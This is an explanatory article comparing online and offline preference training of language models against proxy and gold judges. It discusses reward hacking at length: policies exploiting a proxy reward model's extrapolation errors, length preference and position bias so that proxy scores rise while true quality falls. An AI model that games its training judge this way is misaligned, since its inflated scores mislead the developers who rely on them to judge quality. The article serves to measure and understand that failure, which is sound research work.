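# Online and offline preference training against the same judge: how much of the online advantage is real quality

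## What are online training, offline training, a proxy judge and a gold judge?

Preference training moves a language model toward the responses that a judge prefers. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns from example answers to typical requests. The model produced by supervised fine-tuning is called the SFT model. Good example answers are expensive to write, and comparing two answers is often easier than writing one, so preference training uses comparisons. A person, or another model standing in for a person, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

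The model being trained is called the policy. In online training, the policy writes new responses as it learns, and a judge scores them. In offline training, the policy learns from a fixed set of response pairs that a judge labelled beforehand. The judge used in training is called the proxy judge. Online training usually ends with the higher score from the proxy judge, but that judge makes mistakes, and the policy may have learned them along with the judge's standards. Experimenters therefore also score the trained policy's responses with a stronger judge, called the gold judge, whose scores stand in for true quality and are never used directly to train the policy.

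### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The usual way to turn a pile of such pairs into a score is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their qualities:

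P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses of equal quality each win half the time. A response that leads by one point wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Raw scores from two judges are therefore comparable only after they are put on a common scale.

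A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number for a whole response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to train one, which is to add this layer to the SFT model and adjust the network to minimize the following loss, averaged over the labelled pairs.

Reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

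The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one. The loss constrains scores only on responses like those in the labelled pairs. The reward model extrapolates on all other responses, and this extrapolation causes much of the trouble with proxy judges.

### The objective that both methods share

With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan is to train the policy for the highest possible reward. In practice developers subtract a charge for drifting away from the SFT model:

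maximize E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

π is the policy and π₀ is the SFT model. The first term is the average reward of responses that the policy writes. The second contains the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy writes more text that the SFT model would rarely write. The coefficient τ (β in many papers) sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves variety so that the policy doesn't collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

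This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

The best policy gives each response its probability under the SFT model, multiplied by exp(reward/τ) and divided by Z(x), the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. A one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds against another by about 2.7 at τ = 1 and by about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. We can't use the formula directly because Z(x) sums over every response the model could write. PPO and DPO both avoid computing that sum.

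### PPO: learning from fresh samples

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version of the pipeline for text, with human labels, a reward model fitted to them, and then PPO with a KL penalty. One round of training goes like this:

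1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the score counts as a reward on the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Every token also carries a small penalty: τ times the log of its probability under the policy over its probability under the SFT model.
3. A further network, the value model, predicts from the unfinished response how much reward is still to come. The difference between what came and what the value model predicted is the advantage, A.
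4. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The policy, slightly changed, writes new responses, and the round begins again.

PPO's own contribution lies in the fourth step. Let ρ be a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

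with ε at, say, 0.2. Once a good token has become 20% more likely than it was at sampling time, pushing it further earns nothing until the next round. The limit matters a great deal. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all.

The clip restrains each step, while the KL penalty restrains the total distance from the SFT model. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), uses the per-token penalty to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model. PPO is heavy to run because it needs three models besides the policy: the SFT model for the penalty, the reward model, and a value model, which *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) initializes from the reward model.

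*DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

### DPO and IPO: learning from fixed pairs

DPO reaches for the same optimum by algebra. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the exact solution so that the reward stands alone:

r(x, y) = τ · log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + τ · log Z(x)

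The intractable Z(x) is still there, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference that mentions only the policy and the SFT model. Write h for the amount by which the policy has moved toward the preferred response more than toward the rejected one:

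h = log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))

DPO loss = −log σ(τh)

This is the reward-model loss with τh in place of the difference in rewards. Training starts at the SFT model, where h = 0 for every pair. Each step raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with more weight on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. The policy generates no text during training, and there is no separate reward model or value model. DPO therefore needs less compute and is easier to get working, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, attributes its impact to these advantages.

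In theory, neither online nor offline training should do better. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the DPO loss and the KL-regularized objective have the same best policy, provided the KL-regularized objective uses the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward model and that model's scores are finite. This holds even if real preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry. But the theorem assumes ideal optimization and full knowledge of the preferences. If online training does better in an experiment, the cause has to be something the theorem leaves out, such as limited data, imperfect fitting, or the particular responses each method learns from.

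The finite-score condition fails more often than one might expect. With only a few labels per pair, it is common for one response to win every recorded comparison, even if its true win rate is, say, 80%. Bradley–Terry can match a 100% win rate only with an infinite gap in reward, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the loser's probability goes to zero, whatever the value of τ. The drift penalty, which τ is supposed to control, can therefore stop working. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that a separate reward model gives some accidental protection, since in practice it never fits the labels well enough to produce infinite rewards.

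Their remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO), which keeps h and replaces the logistic curve with a squared error:

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

The loss is now lowest when h equals 1/(2τ), and it rises if h goes further. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the SFT model and the first is always preferred. DPO pushes the probability of the first response toward 1 at any τ, while IPO settles at 62% when τ = 1 and at 99% when τ = 0.1. The paper's experiments on this point used toy problems with three or four possible responses, so they show the mechanism but not how much it matters in a language model.

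### The same loss, run online

Either loss can be used with newly generated pairs. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives offline and online versions of the IPO loss that differ only in the distribution that supplies the two responses. The offline version uses responses from the fixed model that wrote the dataset, while the online version samples them from the current policy. Online training computes the gradient as if the sampled responses were fixed data, so its update rule is the same as in offline training.

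*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a short loop for online training. Each iteration draws a prompt, samples two responses from the current policy, has a large language model choose between them, and takes one step on the DPO or IPO loss. With the DPO loss, this is online DPO. An experimenter can give online and offline DPO the same loss, starting model and judge, so that they differ only in where the pairs come from. Comparing PPO with offline DPO changes the algorithm as well. The paper's own experiments do not isolate the source of the pairs either, because the offline policies learned from stored human labels and the online policies from a language model's choices, so the judge also changed.

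The source of the pairs matters because of what Guo and colleagues call distribution shift. If a different model wrote the stored responses, they already differ from what the SFT model would write. As training changes the policy, the stored responses resemble its output less and less, and offline training doesn't correct faults that appear only after training begins. Sampling new responses from the current policy solves this problem for the policy but not for the reward model, which also learned from a fixed set of pairs. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score text that is less and less like its training data.

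Training online can also change the goal. Offline IPO optimizes a policy to beat the fixed model that produced the dataset. Calandriello and colleagues show that online IPO instead optimizes the policy against itself, and that the solution is the equilibrium of a two-player game. They find that the goal of DPO doesn't change in this way when preferences follow Bradley–Terry, because the solution of the KL-regularized objective is a stationary point of both the online and offline versions.

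### Measuring a proxy judge against a gold judge

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies how badly an imperfect reward model can mislead a policy. Measuring this with people would take a huge number of labels, because someone would have to judge the policy repeatedly as it trains. The paper instead uses a large reward model in place of human judges. The experiment has four steps.

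1. The SFT model writes pairs of responses, and the gold judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, marks the one it scores higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 such comparisons and held back a tenth for testing.
2. A smaller reward model learns from those labels and becomes the proxy judge. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
3. A policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, trains with PPO against the proxy alone.
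4. The gold judge scores the policy's responses at many points along the way.

The gold judge's score is defined as the true quality, so any disagreement between the two judges is the proxy's error. To make the scores comparable, Gao and colleagues shifted both sets so that the starting policy's average score is zero, set the variance of the gold scores to one, and rescaled the proxy scores to match the gold judge's preferences.

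The proxy score rose throughout training, while the gold score rose, flattened and then fell. Overoptimization is the phase in which further training raises the proxy score but the gold score stalls or drops. Inflation is the proxy score minus the gold score, so one policy's lead over another in proxy score equals its lead in gold score plus its extra inflation.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with the curve

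R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. R is the gain in gold score. The coefficient α sets how much true quality each unit of drift buys early on, and β sets how quickly that return shrinks. A little calculus gives the rest. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain at the peak is β times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for easy arithmetic, the peak comes at d = 2.7, a KL divergence of about 7.4, with a gain of 1.36. By d = 7.4 the whole gain has gone and the policy is back at the quality it started from, while its proxy score looks better than ever. (The formula is unreliable very close to d = 0, where it has an infinite slope.)

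The same value of α fit every proxy size, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. With a bigger proxy judge, the gold score therefore peaks higher and at a larger KL divergence. More labels also helped, although with fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy (6 billion parameters) gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

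Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extrapolation. For example, longer answers might always be better in the proxy's training data, so the proxy keeps giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Random error could also make part of each gain in proxy score luck. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent noise, and the noise were as variable as quality, half of each gain would be real. In that simple case, though, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score.

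The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't change the gold score at that divergence, so its effect on quality was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, and they ran their other PPO experiments without the penalty.

Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The SFT model generates n responses, and the response with the highest proxy score is kept. The gold score then follows a different curve, d(α − βd). PPO required far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same decline. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimization between different methods. This warning also applies to any plot that compares online and offline training with KL divergence on the horizontal axis.

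The study appeared in October 2022, before DPO existed, and compares only reinforcement learning and best-of-n, so it doesn't show whether an offline policy passes its peak sooner or later than an online one. A recent follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), doesn't show this either, because it used best-of-n and a reweighting of stored samples and trained no policy. It used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score grew in line with √(log M), which increases by only about 40% over that range. The paper also cites work by Rafailov and others, done after the 2022 study, that found the same rise and fall in DPO-type methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit.

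## How can a lead in scores be divided into real quality and exploitation?

An experiment that scores an online and an offline policy with both judges produces four numbers: a proxy score P and a gold score G for each policy. If all four share one scale, the inflation of a policy is

I = P − G

and subtracting the offline policy's proxy score from the online policy's gives

P_on − P_off = (G_on − G_off) + (I_on − I_off)

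The last term is the online policy's extra inflation. The equation holds for any four numbers, so it doesn't show that the extra inflation comes from exploitation, meaning that the policy has learned to trigger the proxy's mistakes. Its terms also depend on when in training the experimenter takes the scores.

### An invented example

The win rates in this table are invented. Each is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks the policy's output over a fixed baseline's.

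| Policy | Win rate by proxy | Win rate by gold | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| Online, earlier checkpoint | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Online, later checkpoint | 88% | 57% | 31 points |

At the earlier checkpoint, the online policy leads the offline policy by 18 points on the proxy score and 8 points on the gold score. The remaining 10 points are extra inflation. After more training, the proxy lead grows to 26 points, but the online policy now trails by 3 points on the gold score, so the extra inflation is 29 points. Anyone who looked only at the proxy scores would conclude that the additional training had helped.

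Reporting the split in points is safer than reporting it as a percentage. As a percentage, the real share of the online lead is 8/18, or 44%, but it falls to −12% at the later checkpoint. If the two policies had almost the same proxy score, the divisor would be close to zero and the percentage could take any value.

### Both judges need the same units

Win rates give P and G a common unit with fairly little work, provided that both judges compare the same responses with the same baseline. Raw reward scores need shifting and rescaling first, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Dividing each score by its own starting value instead can give badly misleading results.

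Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model by DPO at three strengths of the drift penalty, then trained each resulting policy online against the average score of three small reward models. They measured true quality as accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. To compare reward with accuracy, they divided the reward by its size at the start of online training and the accuracy by its starting value, adding a tiny constant to each divisor to prevent division by zero. They defined the gap as the first ratio minus the second. For the policy with the weakest penalty, the gap reached about −3 million.

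No change in quality is that large. The paper doesn't give a cause, but the likely one is a starting accuracy of zero. The divisor would then be the constant alone, roughly 0.00000012, and a later accuracy of 36% would give a ratio of 3 million. Sahoo and colleagues take the negative gap to mean that the proxy overestimates true performance, but they define the gap as proxy minus truth, so a negative value means the proxy underestimates it.

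The problem may affect the paper's main finding, that a stronger offline penalty leads to more reward hacking later. The paper measures hacking by the area under the positive part of the gap, which was 31 for the weakest penalty, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the strongest. If a near-zero divisor pushed the first run's gap far below zero for part of training, that part added nothing to its total.

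Even a reasonable divisor changes what the numbers mean. Going from 5% to 15% accuracy and going from 50% to 60% are both gains of 10 points, but the first triples accuracy and the second raises it by a fifth. Once each judge's score has its own divisor, P and G are no longer in the same unit, so the equation above doesn't apply.

### Inflation without exploitation

Gao and colleagues treat the gap between proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far the policy exploits the proxy. Other factors can produce the same gap, and some can hide exploitation.

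Noise is one of them. For the simple case of a proxy score that is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, Gao and colleagues give the expected gain in gold score as

gold gain = proxy gain × V_q / (V_q + V_n)

where V_q is the variance of quality and V_n the variance of the noise. If the noise is a third as variable as quality, three quarters of any proxy gain is real. An offline policy that gains 4 points by proxy has really gained 3, with 1 point of inflation. An online policy that gains 8 has really gained 6, with 2 points of inflation. The online policy has twice the inflation only because it went twice as far, and neither policy has found a systematic flaw in the judge.

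The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to the gold score, d(α − β log d), suggests a way to separate this part from the rest. The proxy score rises roughly in a straight line, s·d, so subtracting gives

I(d) ≈ (s − α)d + βd log d

They attribute the difference between s and α to noise and most of the β term to extrapolation. With α = 1 and β = 0.5 again, and an invented slope of s = 1.2, the total inflation at the gold peak (d = 2.7) is 1.90, of which 0.54 comes from noise and 1.36 from extrapolation. The split is approximate because a straight line predicted the proxy scores poorly.

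A badly calibrated proxy can also inflate scores even when it ranks every response correctly. Gao and colleagues' gold labels recorded a winner however narrow the margin, so they overstated the certainty of each preference. A proxy trained on such labels might double every difference in score. If a policy's responses lead the baseline by half a point, the policy should win 62% of the time, but this proxy would predict 73%. The extra 11 points don't come from a ranking error that the policy could exploit. Gao and colleagues' rescaling corrected for this. Counting which response scores higher, instead of averaging the predicted probabilities, also avoids the problem, because doubling a difference doesn't change its sign.

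Counted wins have a different weakness, because random errors in the proxy can hide exploitation. If a proxy reverses 10% of the gold judge's verdicts at random, a policy with a gold win rate of 60% gets 58% by proxy, and one with 80% gets 74%. Inflation is then -2 points for the first policy and -6 for the better one. If the better policy also gained 4 points by exploiting the proxy, both would show inflation of -2, and the exploitation would not appear in the equation.

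Win rates also saturate because they can't exceed 100%. Suppose two policies learn the same trick, which adds half a point to each of their proxy scores. A policy that truly wins 50% of comparisons rises to 62% by proxy, while one that truly wins 90% rises only to 94%. The same exploitation inflates the first win rate by 12 points and the second by 4. Converting win rates to log-odds, log(w / (1 − w)), removes this effect. In the invented example, the earlier online checkpoint's leads become 0.90 by proxy and 0.35 by gold, so the gold lead is 39% of the proxy lead, rather than the 44% given by win rates.

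More direct evidence of exploitation comes from checking whether the proxy can still rank the policy's own responses. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this while training a model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They trained it online with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by their spread within the group. Every 50 steps, they measured how often the proxy and the gold judge agreed on which of two current responses was better. As the policy moved away from the SFT model, agreement fell toward 50%, the level expected by chance, while the proxy score kept rising and the gold score collapsed. Poor calibration and saturation can't explain the fall in agreement, because neither changes the order of two responses. Ordinary noise could explain some of it, since responses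 that grow more alike are harder to rank.

### Which checkpoints to compare

In the invented example the online policy beats the offline one by 8 points or loses to it by 3, depending on the checkpoint. Ono and colleagues found a much larger reversal when they trained the same 1-billion-parameter model with DPO. These are the shares of comparisons in which the gold judge preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one:

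| Method | Final checkpoint | Best checkpoint by gold |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (offline) | 49.2% | 52.3% |
| Dr. GRPO (online) | 21.0% | 55.8% |

The offline policy leads by 28 points at the end of training, but the online policy leads by 3.5 points if we compare their best checkpoints. The smaller lead is fragile because the online method's best win rate had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across three runs, and the paper gives no spread for DPO. The 28-point lead is far outside that noise, but it depends on training for 2,000 steps, since a shorter run might have ended near the online policy's peak.

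Matching the number of steps doesn't remove this dependence. On a similar summarization task, Guo and colleagues tracked online and offline DPO for about 12,000 steps. The offline policy's win rate dropped sharply at around step 3,500, and the online policy overtook it only after step 4,000. An experimenter who stopped both at step 3,000 would have concluded that offline training was better. Each online step also takes more compute, because it includes generating and judging new responses.

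Many experimenters compare policies at equal KL divergence instead. This is the usual measure of optimization effort, and Aouad and colleagues still describe it that way in September 2026. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) seems to support this choice, because the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also describes the GPT-4 win rates of DPO-type methods. But a formula can fit two methods without a unit of KL divergence meaning the same thing in both, and Gao and colleagues explain why it need not. A policy can change its wording in ways that increase KL divergence but affect neither judge's score. A small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior substantially while adding almost no KL divergence. If more of one method's KL divergence comes from changes that don't affect the scores, a comparison at equal KL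 counts that as a difference in quality.

Matching on proxy score has a cleaner interpretation. The left side of the equation becomes zero, so

G_on − G_off = −(I_on − I_off)

and whichever policy has less inflation is better by exactly that amount. The comparison measures how efficiently each method turns proxy score into quality, which isn't the same as how good it can get. Suppose that the online policy in the invented example had passed 62% by proxy early in training, with a gold win rate of 59%. It would have trailed the offline policy by 1 point there and still gone on to reach 68%. Gao and colleagues saw this pattern with PPO and best-of-n sampling. PPO at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

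Comparing each method's best checkpoint shows how good the method can get, but picking that checkpoint by gold score uses information that a practitioner doesn't have. In the invented example, a practitioner who picked the checkpoint with the highest proxy score would choose the later online one, which has a gold win rate of 57%.

Two papers used compromises to choose checkpoints. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the proxy's score on about 470 held-out prompts, normalized for response length because they knew the proxy favored long answers. Guo and colleagues used manual inspection and the win rate according to Gemini Pro, a language model not used in training, and only then showed the chosen policies' responses to human raters. A practitioner can use either rule, although length normalization guards against only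 one flaw.

Settings such as the learning rate and the KL penalty raise the same issue. Ono and colleagues chose them for every method by gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, trying six KL penalties for the online method, so even their final-checkpoint results rely on some gold information. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also overstates quality. A win rate near 50% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the highest-scoring of several equally good checkpoints will probably look better than it is. Selecting on one set of prompts and reporting results on another removes this bias.

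### Three designs that all use "the same judge"

Experimenters describe several different set-ups as giving online and offline training the same judge. The inflation terms mean different things in each.

| Design | What the offline policy learns from | What the online policy learns from |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fixed pairs with gold labels | Scores from a proxy that was fitted to those gold labels |
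| B | Fixed pairs that the proxy labelled | The same proxy's scores for new responses |
| C | Fixed pairs that an LLM judge labelled | The same LLM judge's choices between new responses |

Design A gives both methods the same stock of gold labels. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this design. Ono and colleagues used it too, with the SFT model writing two summaries for each of about 116,000 posts and the gold judge labelling the pairs. The design can show which method gets more quality out of a fixed labelling budget, which matters to anyone paying for human labels. A gold lead for online training is strong evidence here, because the online policy had to learn through a proxy that added its own errors.

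However, design A can't show which method is more prone to exploiting a judge, because the offline policy is never trained against the proxy. An experimenter can still score the offline policy's responses with the proxy afterwards and compute an inflation, but a low value would not show that the offline method resists exploitation, since the policy had no chance to learn that proxy's particular mistakes. The offline policy may instead have overfitted the labelled pairs, which would lower its gold score without necessarily raising its proxy score. The extra inflation in design A therefore mostly reflects the online policy's exploitation of the proxy.

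In design B, both policies are trained toward the same flawed target, so their inflations are comparable. For example, Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used one reward model, Athene-RM-8B, throughout. For offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses before training began, and each pair consisted of the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt. Online DPO built its pairs in the same way, but from the current policy's responses. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, with a correction for length, GPT-4o as an outside judge gave the offline policy a win rate of 39.4% and the online policy 62.8%. The older GPT-4-1106 gave them 53.2% and 83.1%. The online lead is 23 points with the first judge and 30 with the second, so even the gold term depends on which outside judge is used. Calculating inflation as well would require the reward model's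 own win rates on the same comparisons.

Design B gives the offline policy label errors that design A would have spared it, so it doesn't show how offline training would perform with gold labels. It also gives the two policies unequal numbers of judgments. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes through the prompts. On each pass, an offline policy sees the same pairs again, while an online policy gets newly judged responses, so part of any online lead may come from the additional judgments. This may not matter to a developer who already has a reward model, since its judgments are cheap, but it would matter to someone who pays people for every label.

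Design C replaces the reward model with a language model that reads two responses and picks one. The comparison by Guo and colleagues comes close, but it changes the judge, whereas design C holds the judge constant. Design C also removes one source of error, because nobody has to fit a reward model to a limited set of pairs. It can therefore show what new samples add when the judge doesn't depend on such a fit, but not how much a policy would exploit a fitted reward model. A fitted reward model may fail in quite different ways from an LLM judge. The LLM judge still has biases, such as a preference for whichever response comes first, which Guo and colleagues countered by asking for a verdict in both orders and averaging the results. In all three designs, any gain from exploiting an error that the training judge shares with the gold judge counts as quality, not inflation.

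## Does sampling online still help when a gold judge does the scoring?

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most direct test of this question. They trained policies online and offline from the same SFT model with the same loss, and had a gold judge score the results. Online training produced the better policy on all four datasets, although its lead at the peak was small on two of them.

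### The same loss on four datasets

The datasets were OpenAI's collection of summaries, Anthropic's collections of helpful and harmless dialogue, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. The procedure was the same for each dataset.

1. A model with 11 billion parameters learned to predict the original human preferences and became the gold judge.
2. The gold judge relabelled every pair in the training split.
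3. For offline training, a policy with 770 million parameters learned from the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss.
4. For online training, a proxy judge with 770 million parameters learned from the same relabelled pairs. A second copy of the starting policy then trained with the IPO loss on pairs of its own fresh responses, which the proxy labelled.
5. The gold judge compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline policy on 2,048 prompts.

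This is design A from the previous section. Both methods depend on the same gold labels, but the online policy uses them indirectly.

Both judges are preference models, which take two responses together and return the probability that the first is better. Such models tend to favor the response in one position. Tang and colleagues shuffled the order during the judges' training, but some bias remained, and they found that online training could easily exploit it. They therefore queried the proxy in both orders and compared the two outputs, so their result excludes this exploitation.

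The budget is the KL divergence from the SFT model. The paper's formula for it inverts the ratio, which would make every value zero or negative; it should average log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). The main text also misprints the target in the IPO loss as β/2, where the appendix implies 1/(2β). Neither misprint seems to affect the experiments.

As KL divergence grew, the gold win rate rose and then fell for both online and offline policies. At equal KL divergence, the online policies generally scored higher, and they peaked higher on every dataset. The difference was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena.

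The paper shows these win rates only as scatter plots, so the gaps can't be read exactly. Near 50%, a win rate on 2,048 prompts has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a lead of less than about 3 points between two policies could be chance. Tang and colleagues call the gap statistically significant across the four datasets together. That claim is easier to accept for the overall pattern than for harmlessness or Chatbot Arena alone. On Chatbot Arena, online and offline training performed about equally once the policy had 3 billion parameters.

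### Which method the design favors

Two choices helped the offline method, which makes the online lead more convincing.

First, the two methods were tuned differently. Tang and colleagues tried three learning rates, three penalty strengths and two training lengths for the offline method and pooled the results, while they used a single configuration for the online method. The offline method therefore had more chances to find a good setting or get a lucky score. But the online configuration came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on the summarization data. That tuning can't explain the large gap on helpfulness, because nobody tuned the online configuration for that dataset.

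The two policies also learned from different labels. The offline policy's labels came directly from the gold judge, while the online policy's came only from a proxy that imitates the judge.

Other choices in the experiment helped, or may have helped, online training. With 32 pairs per step, the online policy had learned from 128,000 newly written pairs by step 4,000. An offline policy that trained for 20,000 steps went over the same stored pairs several times. Tang and colleagues didn't try to equalize compute. Their result applies to a developer who has a fixed stock of gold labels and enough compute to generate and judge a lot of text.

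The evaluation prompts came from the training split. The proxy was trained on gold labels for responses to those prompts, so it probably scored new responses to them more accurately than responses to unfamiliar prompts. The offline policy was also trained on those prompts, so it's hard to say which method gained more.

The baseline is a stranger choice, because Tang and colleagues trained it online, directly against the gold judge. If the gold judge gave each response a single score, the choice of opponent would rarely change which policy came out ahead. But a preference model that takes both responses as input can be inconsistent, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, so a ranking against one opponent may not hold against another. This opponent may also have learned the gold judge's quirks. Human-written responses would have been a useful second baseline. Ono and colleagues used them, but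 also changed the loss between methods.

Tang and colleagues evaluated policies only with the gold judge, which is the biggest gap for our question. Online training led in gold score, but we don't know by how much it led in proxy score, so we can't tell from the experiment what fraction of a proxy lead is real. The experiment also leaves out PPO, which has no obvious offline version to compare it with.

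### When the gold judge labels the new responses

In that experiment, online training could show a gain only if it overcame the proxy's errors. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* by having the gold judge label the new responses too.

The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Open-LLaMA model, the prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and the gold judge was UltraRM-13B, a public reward model. Offline DPO trained on about 77,000 gold-labelled pairs. The online version started with 25,000 of those pairs, then used the other 52,000 labels on new pairs over three rounds. In each new pair, the current policy wrote one response and the starting model wrote the other. Both versions used the DPO loss and the same number of gold labels. Because the online version sampled in only three rounds rather than at every step, this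 tests a fairly weak form of online training.

| Method | Labels on newly generated responses | Gold reward, helpfulness prompts | Gold reward, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | None | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| RSO | Proxy | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Multi-step RSO | Proxy | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| DPO with online rounds | Gold | 2.67 | 2.46 |

The online rounds added 0.52 to the gold reward, and the resulting policy beat offline DPO in 67% of the gold judge's comparisons. When GPT-4, which had no part in the training, compared the two policies on 100 prompts, the online policy won 42, lost 13 and tied 45. The offline policy had some help, because Xiong and colleagues used the gold judge to choose its checkpoint after finding that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was usually worse.

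The unfamiliar prompts came from UltraFeedback, a different dataset. There the lead grew to 0.75, so in this experiment at least the online advantage didn't depend on testing with the prompts used in training. (GPT-4's verdict on the unfamiliar prompts is unclear. The paper gives the online policy a score of 59% in one table, but the wins and ties in another imply 52% and are identical to the entry for RSO, which looks like a copying error.)

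The same judge, UltraRM-13B, labelled the pairs and scored the results, so there is no separate proxy score to compare against and inflation can't be measured. Any gain the policy made by exploiting a quirk of the judge counts as quality. A preference for longer responses is the obvious candidate, since the online policy's responses grew longer in every round and ended up about 9% longer than those of offline DPO.

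The rows for RSO help with this, and they also bring the proxy back in. RSO, or rejection sampling optimization, fits a reward model to the stored pairs and then tries to collect responses that look as if the ideal policy had written them. It samples from the starting model and keeps each response with probability

exp(−(R − r) / τ)

where r is the response's proxy reward and R is the highest reward possible for that prompt. The proxy labels pairs of the surviving responses, and DPO trains on them. The trouble is that almost nothing survives. If a typical response is one point below the best and τ is 0.1, the method keeps about one response in 22,000. With a realistic sampling budget, the survivors are a poor imitation of the ideal policy's output.

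Xiong and colleagues therefore split the process into steps. Each step samples from the policy from the previous step and aims at a slightly more demanding target. With 11 steps and the same one-point gap, each step would accept about 40% of responses.

They classify both versions of RSO as offline because neither uses new gold labels. But multi-step RSO trains on responses from a policy that keeps improving, and a judge scores those responses during training, which is most of what online training means here. Its gold reward was 0.44 higher than offline DPO's, which is 85% of the gain from the rounds with new gold labels. Its average response was almost exactly as long as offline DPO's, so length can't account for the improvement.

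This is the paper's closest match to the experiment by Tang and colleagues, and their results agree. Even with its mistakes, a proxy trained on the same gold labels as the offline policy led to a policy that the gold judge scored higher than the offline one. The table gives single values without error bars, so I wouldn't read much into the 0.08 gap between proxy and gold labels.

### Newer models and more reliable judges

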